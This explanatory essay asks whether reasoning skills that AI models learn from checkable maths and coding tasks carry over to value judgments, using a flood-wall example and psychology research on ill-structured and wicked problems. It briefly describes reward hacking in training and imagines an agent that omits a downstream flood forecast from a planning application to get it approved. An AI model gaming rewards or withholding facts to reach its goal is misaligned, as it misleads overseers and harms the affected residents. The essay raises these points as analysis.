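# Will AI skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to value judgments?

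## What are checkable tasks, and what would transfer from them mean?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. It first learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of human writing. Since about 2024, developers have added a second kind of training. They give the model problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, mostly in mathematics and programming, and adjust the model so that right answers become more likely. These problems are checkable tasks (researchers usually write "verifiable"), and models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first well-known family, o1, in September 2024.

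Much of what people want help with has no such answer. A value judgment is a judgment about what is better or what someone ought to do, and facts and logic alone do not settle it. When training makes a model better at checkable tasks, does it also make the model better at value judgments? When training on one kind of task changes performance on another, for better or worse, researchers call the effect transfer.

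*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training language models, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Mathematics contests set much harder problems, but many of those also have a single number as the answer. A town council deciding whether to build a flood wall faces a different kind of problem. The wall would protect the town centre but send more water into a poorer village downstream. Engineers can estimate how much higher the water would rise there, but they cannot calculate how much damage to the village is acceptable to keep the town centre dry, or whether the town may impose that damage at all.

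### One round of training

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward rather than by imitating human writing, as it did in earlier training. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, though the idea is older. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the company's own version in enough detail to follow a single round of training.

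Take the prime-number problem as the prompt. The model answers it 16 times. Because it chooses each piece of text partly at random, the attempts differ: one counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78, another forgets the 2 and arrives at 75. Each attempt consists of a reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards its answer, and then the answer itself in a marked place. A program reads the marked place and compares the number with 77. Say a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer where they belonged.)

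The program then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. If 4 of the 16 attempts reach 77, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program updates the model's internal numbers to make texts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model keep the process stable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

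DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math contest in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. No one showed the model how to solve a problem, and the check did not depend on how an attempt reached its answer. Training therefore reinforced whatever the successful attempts had in common, including habits that had led to right answers only by luck.

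Models can be trained on programming in the same way. A program can run the model's code against test cases, and any code that passes earns the reward, so the task needs no single correct solution. *Tulu 3* extended the method to instructions with a testable constraint.

When a user makes an open request, such as for an explanation of opportunity cost (another of Lambert's examples), the response should be clear and helpful, but a program can't check this by looking up an answer. The older solution is a reward model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, label the one that people prefer, and train a second model on these preferences to score responses. The score replaces the check, and the rest of the training loop can stay much the same. DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs, using another of its language models instead of people to supply the preferences.

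A reward model can score any response, including an essay about the flood wall. But the score is only a prediction of what graders would like, and a model in training tends to find responses that score higher without being better, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for its mathematics and programming tasks. It did use them for general requests in the last stage of training, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. An exact check stays reliable through far more training than that, which is much of the reason AI progressed faster in mathematics and programming.

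### Why the flood wall is hard to check

AI has advanced much further on checkable tasks than on other tasks. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In July, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect score by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the leading systems of 2025 had scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

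The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) records that volunteers needed about a day to certify it. Mathematicians expect to spend months working out what ideas it contains.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei bases a general claim on such gaps between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking a solution. A sudoku takes a while to fill in but moments to check, whereas a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task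 easy to verify, and the two examples differ greatly in how well they meet them.

| Wei's condition | The contest problem | The flood wall |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Everyone accepts 77 | Town and village can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the wall |
| Fast to verify: seconds per solution | A program compares two numbers | The flood that would test the wall may be decades away |
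| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Thousands of answers in parallel | The town builds one wall or none |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | A wrong number does not pass | A run of dry years makes a reckless decision look wise |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions | Right or wrong only, though averaging over many problems gives a scale | The ranking of designs depends on whether one counts money, homes or fairness |

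The flood wall fails all five, but some of the failures are easier to fix than others. Simulation would largely fix speed and scale, since engineers could test thousands of designs against thousands of storms in a computer model of the river. Wei points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a contest. But whoever wrote the key for the flood wall would already have to make the value judgment of whether to build it.

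The same problem arises if the council chooses a measure instead of an answer. Suppose it grades every plan by the total damage in money. Any program can do the grading. But houses in the poorer village are worth less, so a metre of water there adds less to the total than a metre in the town centre. The measure therefore favours the town before any model has produced a plan.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most of the benchmarks (standard tests) AI researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. That explains why most benchmarks are easy to verify, but it also weakens the evidence for the law, because if researchers rarely measure performance on uncheckable tasks, there will be few records of progress on them, whether or not there was any. The law is also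 about training on a task directly, so it leaves open how AI trained only on contest problems would handle the flood wall question, though Wei does expect a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others.

### What might spill over

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, from spring 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is in which areas besides mathematics and programming a machine can grade answers to hard problems. The second is how far improvement in the graded areas carries over to others.

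Toner distinguishes between having a definite answer and being easy to verify, a difference that matters for value judgments. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet fixed constraints has no single right version, but the constraints are quick to check. In the flood wall case, how high the water will rise in the village is like the chemistry question, because it has a definite answer that takes time to learn. Whether to build the wall is harder to grade than either of Toner's examples, since the parties do not agree on what a good answer would be. Developers can have a language model grade answers on any subject, but Toner notes that nothing guarantees its grades will track what one cares about.

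She pointed to habits that reasoning models seem to have picked up from mathematics and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts and combining the results. These ought to be useful almost anywhere. She guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that the spillover would be large enough for small, hand-made sets of examples (hundreds or thousands per subject) to cover the rest. She acknowledged that nobody had a principled way to predict this.

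People who build the models also have doubts, though milder ones. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that this suggested Amodei doubted the models' ability to generalize. Amodei replied that he was almost certain of a path because Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". In the bad case, he said, many of the gains would carry over but models would still be unable to do some uncheckable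 tasks.

Amodei offered no measurements in that exchange, and he runs a company that sells these models. His examples also have results that are easier to agree on than the flood wall's. A Mars mission is slow and expensive to test, but a crew's safe landing and return would settle most of the argument. Researchers can check whether a gene-editing tool cuts where it should. Only the novel comes close to a problem on which informed people might never agree, and even it doesn't require harming one person to benefit another. Amodei could therefore be right about all three without settling whether AI skills would carry over to the flood wall decision. In an earlier interview with Patel, he was more doubtful about values, saying they were "not guaranteed to emerge with scale" because a model that learns to predict the world learns facts, which don't determine what it should value. He was talking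 about training on text, but a reward for reaching 77 also carries no information about what the town owes the village.

### Reasoning, verdicts and conduct

Part of the disagreement about transfer comes from the word covering several different outcomes. Suppose the council asks a model for advice on the wall, once before the model has had RLVR training and once after. (It has to be the same model. Two commercial products differ in so many ways that a comparison between them cannot show what the training did.)

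The later advice might contain better reasoning. It might trace the water to the village unprompted, get the sums right, and notice that an argument for the wall would also justify something the council has always refused to do. This is the most natural improvement to expect from the training, because good reasoning about the wall uses the same habits of splitting up a problem and rechecking the steps. It is also the easiest to test, at least in part, since opponents and supporters of the wall can agree on whether the advice overlooked the village.

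Better verdicts would be a further achievement, since they require the recommendation itself to improve by some standard. That standard could be public opinion, the opinion of specialists in ethics, consistency with some moral theory, or acceptance by the people who would live with the result. A model could improve by one standard and get worse by another. Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee better verdicts, because a model with a fixed leaning towards the larger population could use its new skill to argue more persuasively for the same recommendation.

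Conduct is what a model does when it has a job to carry out. Developers now use models as agents, which take actions such as editing files and sending messages. Suppose the council has an agent prepare the planning application, with instructions to get it approved. The agent might explain very well, when asked in the abstract, why the villagers deserve a warning, and still leave the downstream forecast out of the file. It would get full marks on a test of ethics questions despite the omission.

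## What is an ill-structured problem, and does solving one take different abilities?

Psychologists have already argued over a version of the transfer question. In the 1960s and 1970s, much of the research on problem solving used puzzles, where the experimenter knows when someone has found the answer. Sceptics doubted that the findings would apply to designing a bridge or running a ministry. The dispute produced the term "ill-structured problem" and a careful argument that solving one takes no special kind of thinking.

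### A composer writes a fugue

The psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of ill-structured problems, which he called ill-defined, in a 1964 paper and a 1965 book, *Cognition and Thought*. He classified problems by how much the solver knows at the outset about the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps. *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces* (Goel, 1992) illustrates the range with two extremes. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a digit, and D is 5. The solver knows what a finished answer looks like and can only substitute digits for letters and add. Someone writing a novel knows part of the starting point and even less of the goal, and has no list of permitted steps.

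Reitman studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same short melody in turn. At the start, the main requirement was that the piece be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint because it leaves much of its content unspecified. The composer filled in the rest along the way, expanding "fugue" into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, then the exposition into a theme and material to set against it, and so on down to single motives. Reitman compared this to how a grammar expands a sentence into a subject and a predicate.

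The council deciding on the flood wall also works under open constraints. Everyone may agree that the plan must be fair to the village, but somebody still has to decide whether fairness rules out any extra water or only damage that the town doesn't pay for.

### Simon's list

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, took up Reitman's examples in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He had worked with Allen Newell on the General Problem Solver, an early program meant to solve many kinds of problem with the same methods. Simon objected that people define an ill-structured problem only by what it lacks, much as they define a UFO as something in the sky that nobody can explain. Investigators can explain one sighting after another, but they can't show that the category is empty while a single case remains unexplained. The term also gives no hint of how anyone solves such problems,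 so Simon wanted a positive description of them.

For that he first had to say what a well-structured problem is. He found a formal definition impossible and settled for a list of features that a problem can have to a greater or lesser degree. The list relies on the idea of a problem space, meaning all the situations a solver could reach or consider. In one classic puzzle, missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The problem space there consists of every way of dividing the travellers and the boat between the banks. Simon's features are, in plainer words:

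- A definite test, which a machine could apply, tells the solver whether a proposed solution is right.
- A problem space can represent the starting point, the goal and everything the solver might reach or consider on the way.
- It can represent every permitted step, and also the forbidden steps that a solver might think about.
- It can represent anything the solver could come to know about the problem.
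- If the problem involves acting in the outside world, it reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

Simon concludes that the world almost never presents anyone with a well-structured problem, and that people make problems well structured by preparing them for a solver. He argues that even proving a theorem in formal logic is ill structured for some solvers, if the problem space must contain in advance every resource they might use. A program can check the proof and the outside world doesn't interfere, but a person may find the proof by borrowing the shape of a different one or by reasoning about the logic from outside it. Chess is ill structured because no one can calculate the best move, although one exists in principle. Players and programs instead estimate how good each position is, then find out from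 the opponent's reply how wrong they were.

A checkable task therefore need not be well structured. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its computer check, but nobody could have listed beforehand all the ideas that a proof might need. So a model trained on hard mathematics does practice on problems that are ill structured in some of Simon's senses. RLVR cannot provide practice without a definite test, because the test produces the reward. The flood wall problem lacks several things on Simon's list, and the definite test is the one that training on mathematics does not teach a model to do without.

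### The architect's method

Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which the architect "will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it as a constraint. The architect has no test for the finished design and no complete list of possible shapes or materials. The materials could include marble, camel hides or ice.

The architect starts anyway. The words "designing a house" bring to mind early decisions, such as the lot, the style and the number of storeys. The architect then divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. Thinking about the heating brings up more requirements, which the architect remembers or finds in a handbook. The system should keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit on the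 coldest expected day, when it is 5 below zero, and the walls lose heat at a known rate. An engineer can solve this part by calculation. Simon calls the design well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

Simon attributes this to two alternating mechanisms. One is a problem solver much like his earlier program, which works on the small problem at hand. The other detects familiar features in the unfinished design and retrieves related constraints, goals and options from memory. They have to alternate because the problem solver can process only a little information at a time. Most of what an architect knows is irrelevant at any given moment, though any of it may become relevant later.

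Simon acknowledges that the method has weaknesses. An architect who settles the roof and then turns to the plumbing may undo an earlier decision without noticing, or may never think of a requirement that should have shaped the house. The result also depends on the order of work, so an architect who begins with the façade will end up with a different house from one who begins with the rooms. Large organisations manage the same process more formally. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which about fourteen departments contributed their own requirements and then met to resolve the conflicts between them.

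He argues that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and shifts with the solver's powers, and that there is no reason to think AI systems need "new and hitherto unknown types of problem solving processes" to solve the ill-structured ones. At one point he even suggests that the size of the knowledge base may be the only difference between the two kinds of problem.

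### Where the missing constraints come from

Simon's thesis gives a reason to expect transfer, although he was writing about what a machine would need, not about training. If the same processes solve a logic puzzle and plan a house's heating system, then whatever improves them on puzzles should also help with the house. Simon's problem solver splits a task into parts and checks a result against a requirement, and reasoning models seem to have learned to do both from mathematics and code.

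His second mechanism needs a very large memory of things that might become relevant, which he said the programs of his day lacked. A language model gets something close to this memory from the vast body of text it is trained on, and RLVR trains its problem solving. On Simon's account, a reasoning model is therefore well placed to tackle ill-structured problems. The account leaves open whether RLVR also makes a model better at picking out which part of its memory matters. A model can calculate well and still have the architect's weakness if its reasoning leaves out the village.

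The argument also depends on the missing constraints existing somewhere, so that the solver only has to find them. Simon names memory, the client's instructions and observation of the world as sources. These are enough for the heating system. In the battleship case, the departments competed for space and money, but they all wanted a good ship, and a board had the authority to approve the result. The council has no such common aim. A model can retrieve the flood law and the ways other towns have compensated their neighbours. But its memory holds several familiar, incompatible answers to how much harm to the village is acceptable, and it can't choose between them by retrieval alone.

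Simon's architect faces a mild version of this, since handbooks don't settle matters of style and the architect decides them by habit. That does little harm because the client can hire someone else, an option the villagers downstream don't have.

### Do designers do something different?

Goel thought that Simon had overlooked differences between puzzles and design. The rules of chess define the game, so a player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess. Most constraints on a design, however, are negotiable. If a client asks for a new house and the architect argues for renovating the old one, nobody would say that the architect has broken the rules of design. Natural laws do bind the architect, but they leave most of the design undecided. Goel adds that designs are better or worse rather than right or wrong, that errors can waste money and kill people, and that designers must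 usually imagine the consequences of a choice because they get no immediate feedback.

He expected such differences to show up in how people think, so he compared recordings of people thinking aloud. He had 16 recordings, 12 of professional designers and 4 of people solving puzzles, and reported on five in detail. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a teaching package for a piece of software. For comparison, he used two published recordings of students working on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD. He cut the designers' recordings into statements of about eight seconds each and sorted them by what the speaker was doing.

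The students reached 41% of their statements by explicit deduction, compared with 1.3% for the designers. Most of the designers' statements seemed to come from adapting something they remembered or from plausible but uncertain inferences. The architect divided the post office into 34 parts and made about 83 of the 1,122 possible connections between them (7.4%). One student made 6 of the 30 possible connections between the six columns of the sum (20%). Any column in the puzzle can affect the next, so a solver has to follow the connections, whereas a designer can choose which ones to pursue. The designers also kept partial solutions and improved them, while a student who followed a wrong path usually had to start again, having learned only that the path was wrong.

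Designers sometimes changed the problem to suit what they already knew how to do. An adviser who is best at calculation might likewise turn the flood wall decision into a question of total damage, measured in money.

Five recordings is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than their tasks. The designers were professionals who worked for two to three hours on problems from their own fields, while the students solved a puzzle that needed no special knowledge. Goel also concedes that the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart at the level of single steps, where researchers usually describe problem solving. This supports much of what Simon claimed. People may well use the same elementary steps everywhere but in very different proportions.

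The proportions still matter for transfer. If deduction makes up two-fifths of the work on a puzzle but almost none on a design, someone who becomes much better at deduction will improve far more at the puzzle. Training on programming may transfer to design better than training on arithmetic puzzles does. Like a designer, a programmer decides how to divide up the work and can reach an acceptable result in many ways, even though the training task ends with a fixed set of tests.

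The design researcher Kees Dorst attacked Simon's logic more directly in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes* (2006). He points out that two things can differ even if the boundary between them is vague. (Noon and midnight are different, even though nobody can say at what minute dusk turns into night.) He also finds Simon's reasoning circular. Simon assumes that people can solve only well-structured problems, sees that architects solve ill-structured ones, and concludes that architects must first convert them. Most of the solving then takes place during the conversion, and Simon says little about how the conversion works beyond naming a mechanism that notices and fetches things.

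Simon had anticipated part of this. He and Newell had argued that if the hard part were giving a problem its structure, a person given several puzzles of the same kind would find only the first one difficult. Their argument shows that solving a problem can stay hard after the structure is in place, but not that finding the structure is easy, and Simon granted that people spend much of their effort on it.

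Dorst's deeper objection is that no fixed design problem exists to be converted. In earlier work with Nigel Cross, he had observed that designers develop the problem and the solution together, changing each in response to the other until the two fit. Two architects with different memories will interpret the same request differently, build on those interpretations, and end up solving different problems. Dorst borrows an example from the management scholar Armand Hatchuel about a group of friends meeting on a Saturday night. They can find a good film by searching what is showing in town, but if they want to have a party, they must first work out what sort of party it should be and how the group will decide.

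Dorst proposes replacing the term "design problem" with "paradox", meaning a set of demands that are each valid but can't all be met as things stand. The designer looks for a way to redefine the situation so that they can. The town has a good claim to protection, and the village has a good claim not to lose its homes to provide it. Someone might notice that farmland upstream could hold the water, and the two sides would then be arguing about renting fields instead of about the wall. For Dorst, such an idea counts as a solution only if it makes sense from every relevant point of view, which in practice often means that the people involved accept it. Simon's method could reach the same idea if "flood" happened to call up "farmland". But Simon has no similar requirement that a solution make sense from every point of view, because his architect never has to satisfy opponents.

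Dorst calls his own theory "fledgling" and doesn't test it. His criticisms are strongest against the claim that ill-structured problems are just sequences of well-structured ones. They are less effective against the weaker claim that solving the two kinds of problem involves many of the same processes, which is enough to make some transfer likely.

### Forty years of research on problem solving

In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, the psychologist Stephen Reed (2015) draws on four decades of research to re-examine Simon's thesis. He compares four types of problem: puzzles, puzzles that need a sudden insight, classroom exercises and design tasks. For each type, he asks how people represent the problem, search for a solution, and use analogies and general patterns from memory. He finds studies of each of these processes for all four types. He largely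 agrees with Simon, concluding that the same principles apply to all four, though they "apply differently as problems become more ill structured".

Solving puzzles and designing things differ considerably in some ways. In the river-crossing puzzle, people took 30 moves on average to get five missionaries and five cannibals across, but only 20 when the experimenters suggested a subgoal, an intermediate position to aim for. Designers also work towards subgoals, but they go back to finished parts and revise them. An insight usually solves a puzzle outright, while in design it tends to bring only one step of progress. Analogies can also do harm. When experimenters showed people example toys and asked them to invent a new one, the inventions resembled the examples, even when the experimenters told people to avoid this.

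Reed worked with Simon for six months in 1975 and calls it the highlight of his career, so his verdict isn't neutral. His method also favours that verdict, because terms such as "search" and "representation" are broad enough to describe almost any thinking. Finding a study for every combination shows that psychologists can use the same vocabulary for all four types, but it doesn't show whether a person who gets better at one type gets better at another. Reed also asks, but doesn't settle, whether the social problems that Rittel and Webber called wicked, such as where to put a motorway, are harder than any he considered. He suggests only that they would benefit from a variety of theories.

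### When people fail to use what they know

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from experiments in which people solve one problem and then try another. Several that Reed describes show that transfer can fail even between two well-structured puzzles. In one variant of the river-crossing puzzle, three couples must cross, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present. People who had solved the couples puzzle did better on the missionaries puzzle afterwards, but solving the missionaries puzzle first didn't help with the couples puzzle. Each move in the couples puzzle corresponds to a single move in the missionaries puzzle, whereas a move in the missionaries puzzle corresponds to several possible moves in the couples puzzle.

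In another experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by dividing his army and sending the parts along different roads. They then asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Many participants used the story only after the experimenters told them it might help.

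These people had the solution in memory and could apply it. But Simon's whole account depends on a feature of the problem bringing the right knowledge to mind, and that step failed. In later experiments, people who compared two stories with the same solution formed a more general idea of it and then used it without a hint. If models are similar in this way, the variety of their training problems may matter as much as the number, but experiments on people reading two stories are weak evidence about a program that trains on many thousands of problems.

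Expertise helps with the same step, though within limits. In a study that Reed describes, eight physics students sorted exercises by the objects in them, such as springs and slopes, while eight doctoral students sorted them by the physical law needed to solve them. The doctoral students saw these deeper similarities because they knew a great deal of physics, so they might not see similarities of that kind in a dispute over water.

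### Chemists at the ministry of agriculture

Several studies have given experts a problem from outside their field. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, by the psychologists Schunn and Anderson (1999), describes the best-known one, which James Voss and two colleagues published in 1983. Participants had to imagine heading the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of poor harvests and say how they would raise production. The four groups were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who worked on other regions, chemists on a university faculty, and students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

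Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The chemists, who were accomplished scientists, performed no differently from the undergraduates.

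This result suggests that skill at checkable problems may not carry over. Chemistry has far more definite answers than Soviet farm policy does, and years of success at it seem to have given the chemists no advantage. But Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the skills and lacked the knowledge to use them. A person can't look for the causes of a poor Soviet harvest without knowing how Soviet farms worked. The political scientists who specialized in other regions fit either explanation, since they shared with the Soviet specialists both a way of working and some general knowledge of how governments fail.

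This uncertainty matters for AI because a language model, unlike the chemists, has been trained on text about Soviet agriculture and almost every other subject. If the chemists failed because they lacked knowledge, the study gives no reason to expect a model to fail in the same way. But they may have lacked the habit of working out what the problem was before answering it, and a model trained on ready-made problems might lack that habit too.

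Jan Maarten Schraagen's *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* came closer to separating skill from knowledge by staying within one discipline. Schraagen asked people to plan an experiment in an unfamiliar area. As Schunn and Anderson describe it, the task was to find out what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. Psychologists from other areas were as systematic as specialists in taste and smell, and much more systematic than graduate students. They also shared habits with the specialists, such as running through the experiment in their heads before settling on it. But specialists who rated the plans judged the other psychologists' plans to be much worse. Those plans were logical, but many were unlikely to work for practical reasons.

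Schunn and Anderson then ran their own study, asking 4 memory researchers, 6 psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates to discover why people remember things better when they study them at longer intervals. The participants designed experiments on a computer, which returned realistic results, so they could learn from one attempt and try again. Schunn and Anderson conclude that psychologists use many skills that don't depend on their research area, and that bright, motivated students lack many of these. The ten experts were all psychologists, so the result supports transfer within one discipline, but the study didn't test transfer from chemistry to politics. The task also had a correct explanation to find, which makes it more like the contest problem than the flood wall.

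Experts solving ill-structured problems also tend to leave out the part of an argument that would contain a value judgment. *Toulmin's Model and the Solving of Ill-Structured Problems* (2005) analyses the arguments of experts who were thinking aloud. It uses a well-known scheme in which a warrant is the general rule that connects the evidence to the conclusion. The experts gave plenty of support for their claims but hardly ever stated a warrant. An expert might say that the town shouldn't build the flood wall because the village would flood. The unstated rule is that a town may not protect itself at a poorer neighbour's expense, which the wall's supporters may reject. If training rewarded models for answers that resemble expert reasoning, they might learn to give evidence and a conclusion but leave the rule unstated, which would make it just as hard to examine.

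### Do the same people do well at both?

Another approach is to test the same people on both kinds of problem and compare their scores. Schraw, Dunkle and Bendixen (1995), in *Cognitive processes in well-defined and ill-defined problem solving*, did this with well-defined problems, which had one guaranteed solution, and ill-defined problems, which had several solutions, none of them guaranteed. They predicted that performance on one kind would be independent of performance on the other, and their results supported this. People's beliefs about knowledge, such as where it comes from, were related only to how well they did on the ill-defined problems. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of problem require separate cognitive processes.

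If that is right, Simon is wrong, but the conclusion is stronger than independent scores can support. Graders have to mark answers to open problems by judgment, and their marks are never perfectly consistent. Inconsistent marks hide a real relationship. By a standard formula in the theory of mental tests, the correlation one can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B),

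where a reliability of 1 means that a test measures without error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, the well-defined test has a reliability of 0.8 and the ill-defined one only 0.5. The expected correlation is then about 0.25. In a sample of 50 people, a correlation of that size would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a researcher could easily report no relationship. (These numbers are invented to show the effect and don't come from the study.)

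In *The Relationship Between Well-Structured And Ill-Structured Problem Solving In Multimedia Simulation* (1998), Namsoo Shin Hong found more overlap between the abilities that the two kinds of problem require. Among students working in an astronomy simulation, subject knowledge and skill at justifying an answer were critical for well-structured problems. Both mattered for ill-structured problems too, but success there also depended on metacognition (the ability to watch and direct one's own thinking) and on non-cognitive factors. Shin reported the research again in a 2003 paper with David Jonassen and Steven McGee.

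Hong drew both kinds of problem from astronomy, so students who knew more astronomy had an advantage on both, which could explain part of the overlap. Skill at justification seems more likely to carry over, because giving reasons for an answer is useful in any subject, but checking only the final answer doesn't reward that skill.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) argue that the ability to solve problems is the essence of intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with separate processes for the two kinds of problem. If they are right, people who are good at one kind should tend to be good at the other. But even a strong correlation would be poor evidence of transfer. Tall people tend to be good at both basketball and volleyball, but practising basketball makes nobody taller. To show transfer, a researcher has to train people on one kind of problem and then measure the change on the other.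 Neither Schraw's group nor Hong did that. Nor did Voss, whose chemists had chosen their field and may have differed from the political scientists even before studying any chemistry.

### An architect with brain damage

Brain injuries offer a different kind of evidence because they can take away one ability and leave another. *The Differential Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex in Real-World Problem Solving*, from Goel's laboratory at York University, describes how patients with frontal lobe damage often do well on laboratory puzzles but struggle with real-world tasks. In one such puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Goel attributes the difference to the puzzles being well structured throughout, while real tasks are partly ill structured.

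In 2000, the laboratory published a case study of an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers asked him to redesign their laboratory space and gave the same task to another architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and remarked that it was very simple. He still had his professional knowledge and used it skilfully to work out what the design would need. But he couldn't move from there to designing, and he didn't begin a preliminary design until two-thirds of the session had passed.

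Simon's account does not easily explain this. The patient's memory was supplying constraints, so by that account a small, well-structured problem should soon have appeared for the problem solver to work on. Instead, he got stuck between memory and the problem solver, at the step Dorst had complained that Simon explained too little. Turning a set of requirements into a first rough proposal seems to take something other than knowledge.

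A later study of a group of patients, *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* by Goel, Gossai and colleagues, points the same way. It found that damage to an area at the very front of the right prefrontal cortex impaired planning in realistic tasks but not performance on tower puzzles. The results also went against the older explanation that such patients struggle with anything new.

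Together, the patients are the best evidence that ill-structured problems require an ability that some puzzles don't. But realistic planning tasks also tend to be longer than tower puzzles and involve more to keep track of, so the damaged ability could be one that any long task requires, including a long proof. The injuries also don't show what practice can do for a healthy brain, let alone for a language model, whose abilities may be divided differently.

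## What is special about problems that turn on values?

The people in these experiments redesigned a laboratory, planned a taste test or tried to raise Soviet harvests for an imaginary ministry. The tasks were open-ended, but nobody opposed the goal. In the flood wall case, one side objects to what the other side wants.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning respectively at Berkeley, wrote about such conflicts in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), when Americans were fighting their planners in the courts and the streets. They traced the trouble partly to the planners' earlier success. Professionals had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers. Most people wanted these things, so a plan mainly had to be efficient. The remaining problems were harder to solve, and people now asked who would gain from a plan and who would lose.

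Rittel and Webber called the easier kind of problem tame. Solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves are tame problems, because the solver knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Deciding where to put a freeway or how to respond to crime is a wicked problem. They used "wicked" much as a doctor uses "malignant", and didn't mean that the problems are immoral.

### The flood wall as a wicked problem

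One of the ten properties of wicked problems that Rittel and Webber list is that they have no definitive formulation. In their example, poverty may mean low income, which may come from a weak economy or a lack of skills, and the lack of skills may come from failings in the schools. Each diagnosis implies something to fix. A council that blames its floods on a narrow river channel will ask engineers about walls, while one that blames the houses on low ground will ask what moving them would cost. Neither can gather all the relevant information before considering a remedy, because it needs some idea of the remedy to know what is relevant.

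The council also has no way to tell when it has finished. A contestant who reaches 77 can stop, but a planner can always commission another survey, and in practice stops when time, money or patience runs out. The resulting plan can be good, bad or just good enough, but not true or false. Chemists who disagree about a compound can appeal to criteria they all accept, but shopkeepers in the town and householders in the village are equally entitled to judge the wall, and neither group has the authority to set the criteria for both.

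Building the wall wouldn't settle whether it was the right choice, because a wicked problem has no ultimate test. Suppose the wall holds through three floods, so people feel safe and build more homes behind it. Then a fourth flood comes over the top and does more damage than the first three would have done together without the wall. Whenever the council evaluates the wall, later events could change its conclusion.

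The council also can't try the wall out first. Every attempt at a public work has effects that nobody can undo, whereas a lost chess game rarely matters to anyone but the players. Demolishing the wall after ten years wouldn't bring back the villagers who had moved away, and it would create another wicked problem by exposing the families who had bought homes behind it.

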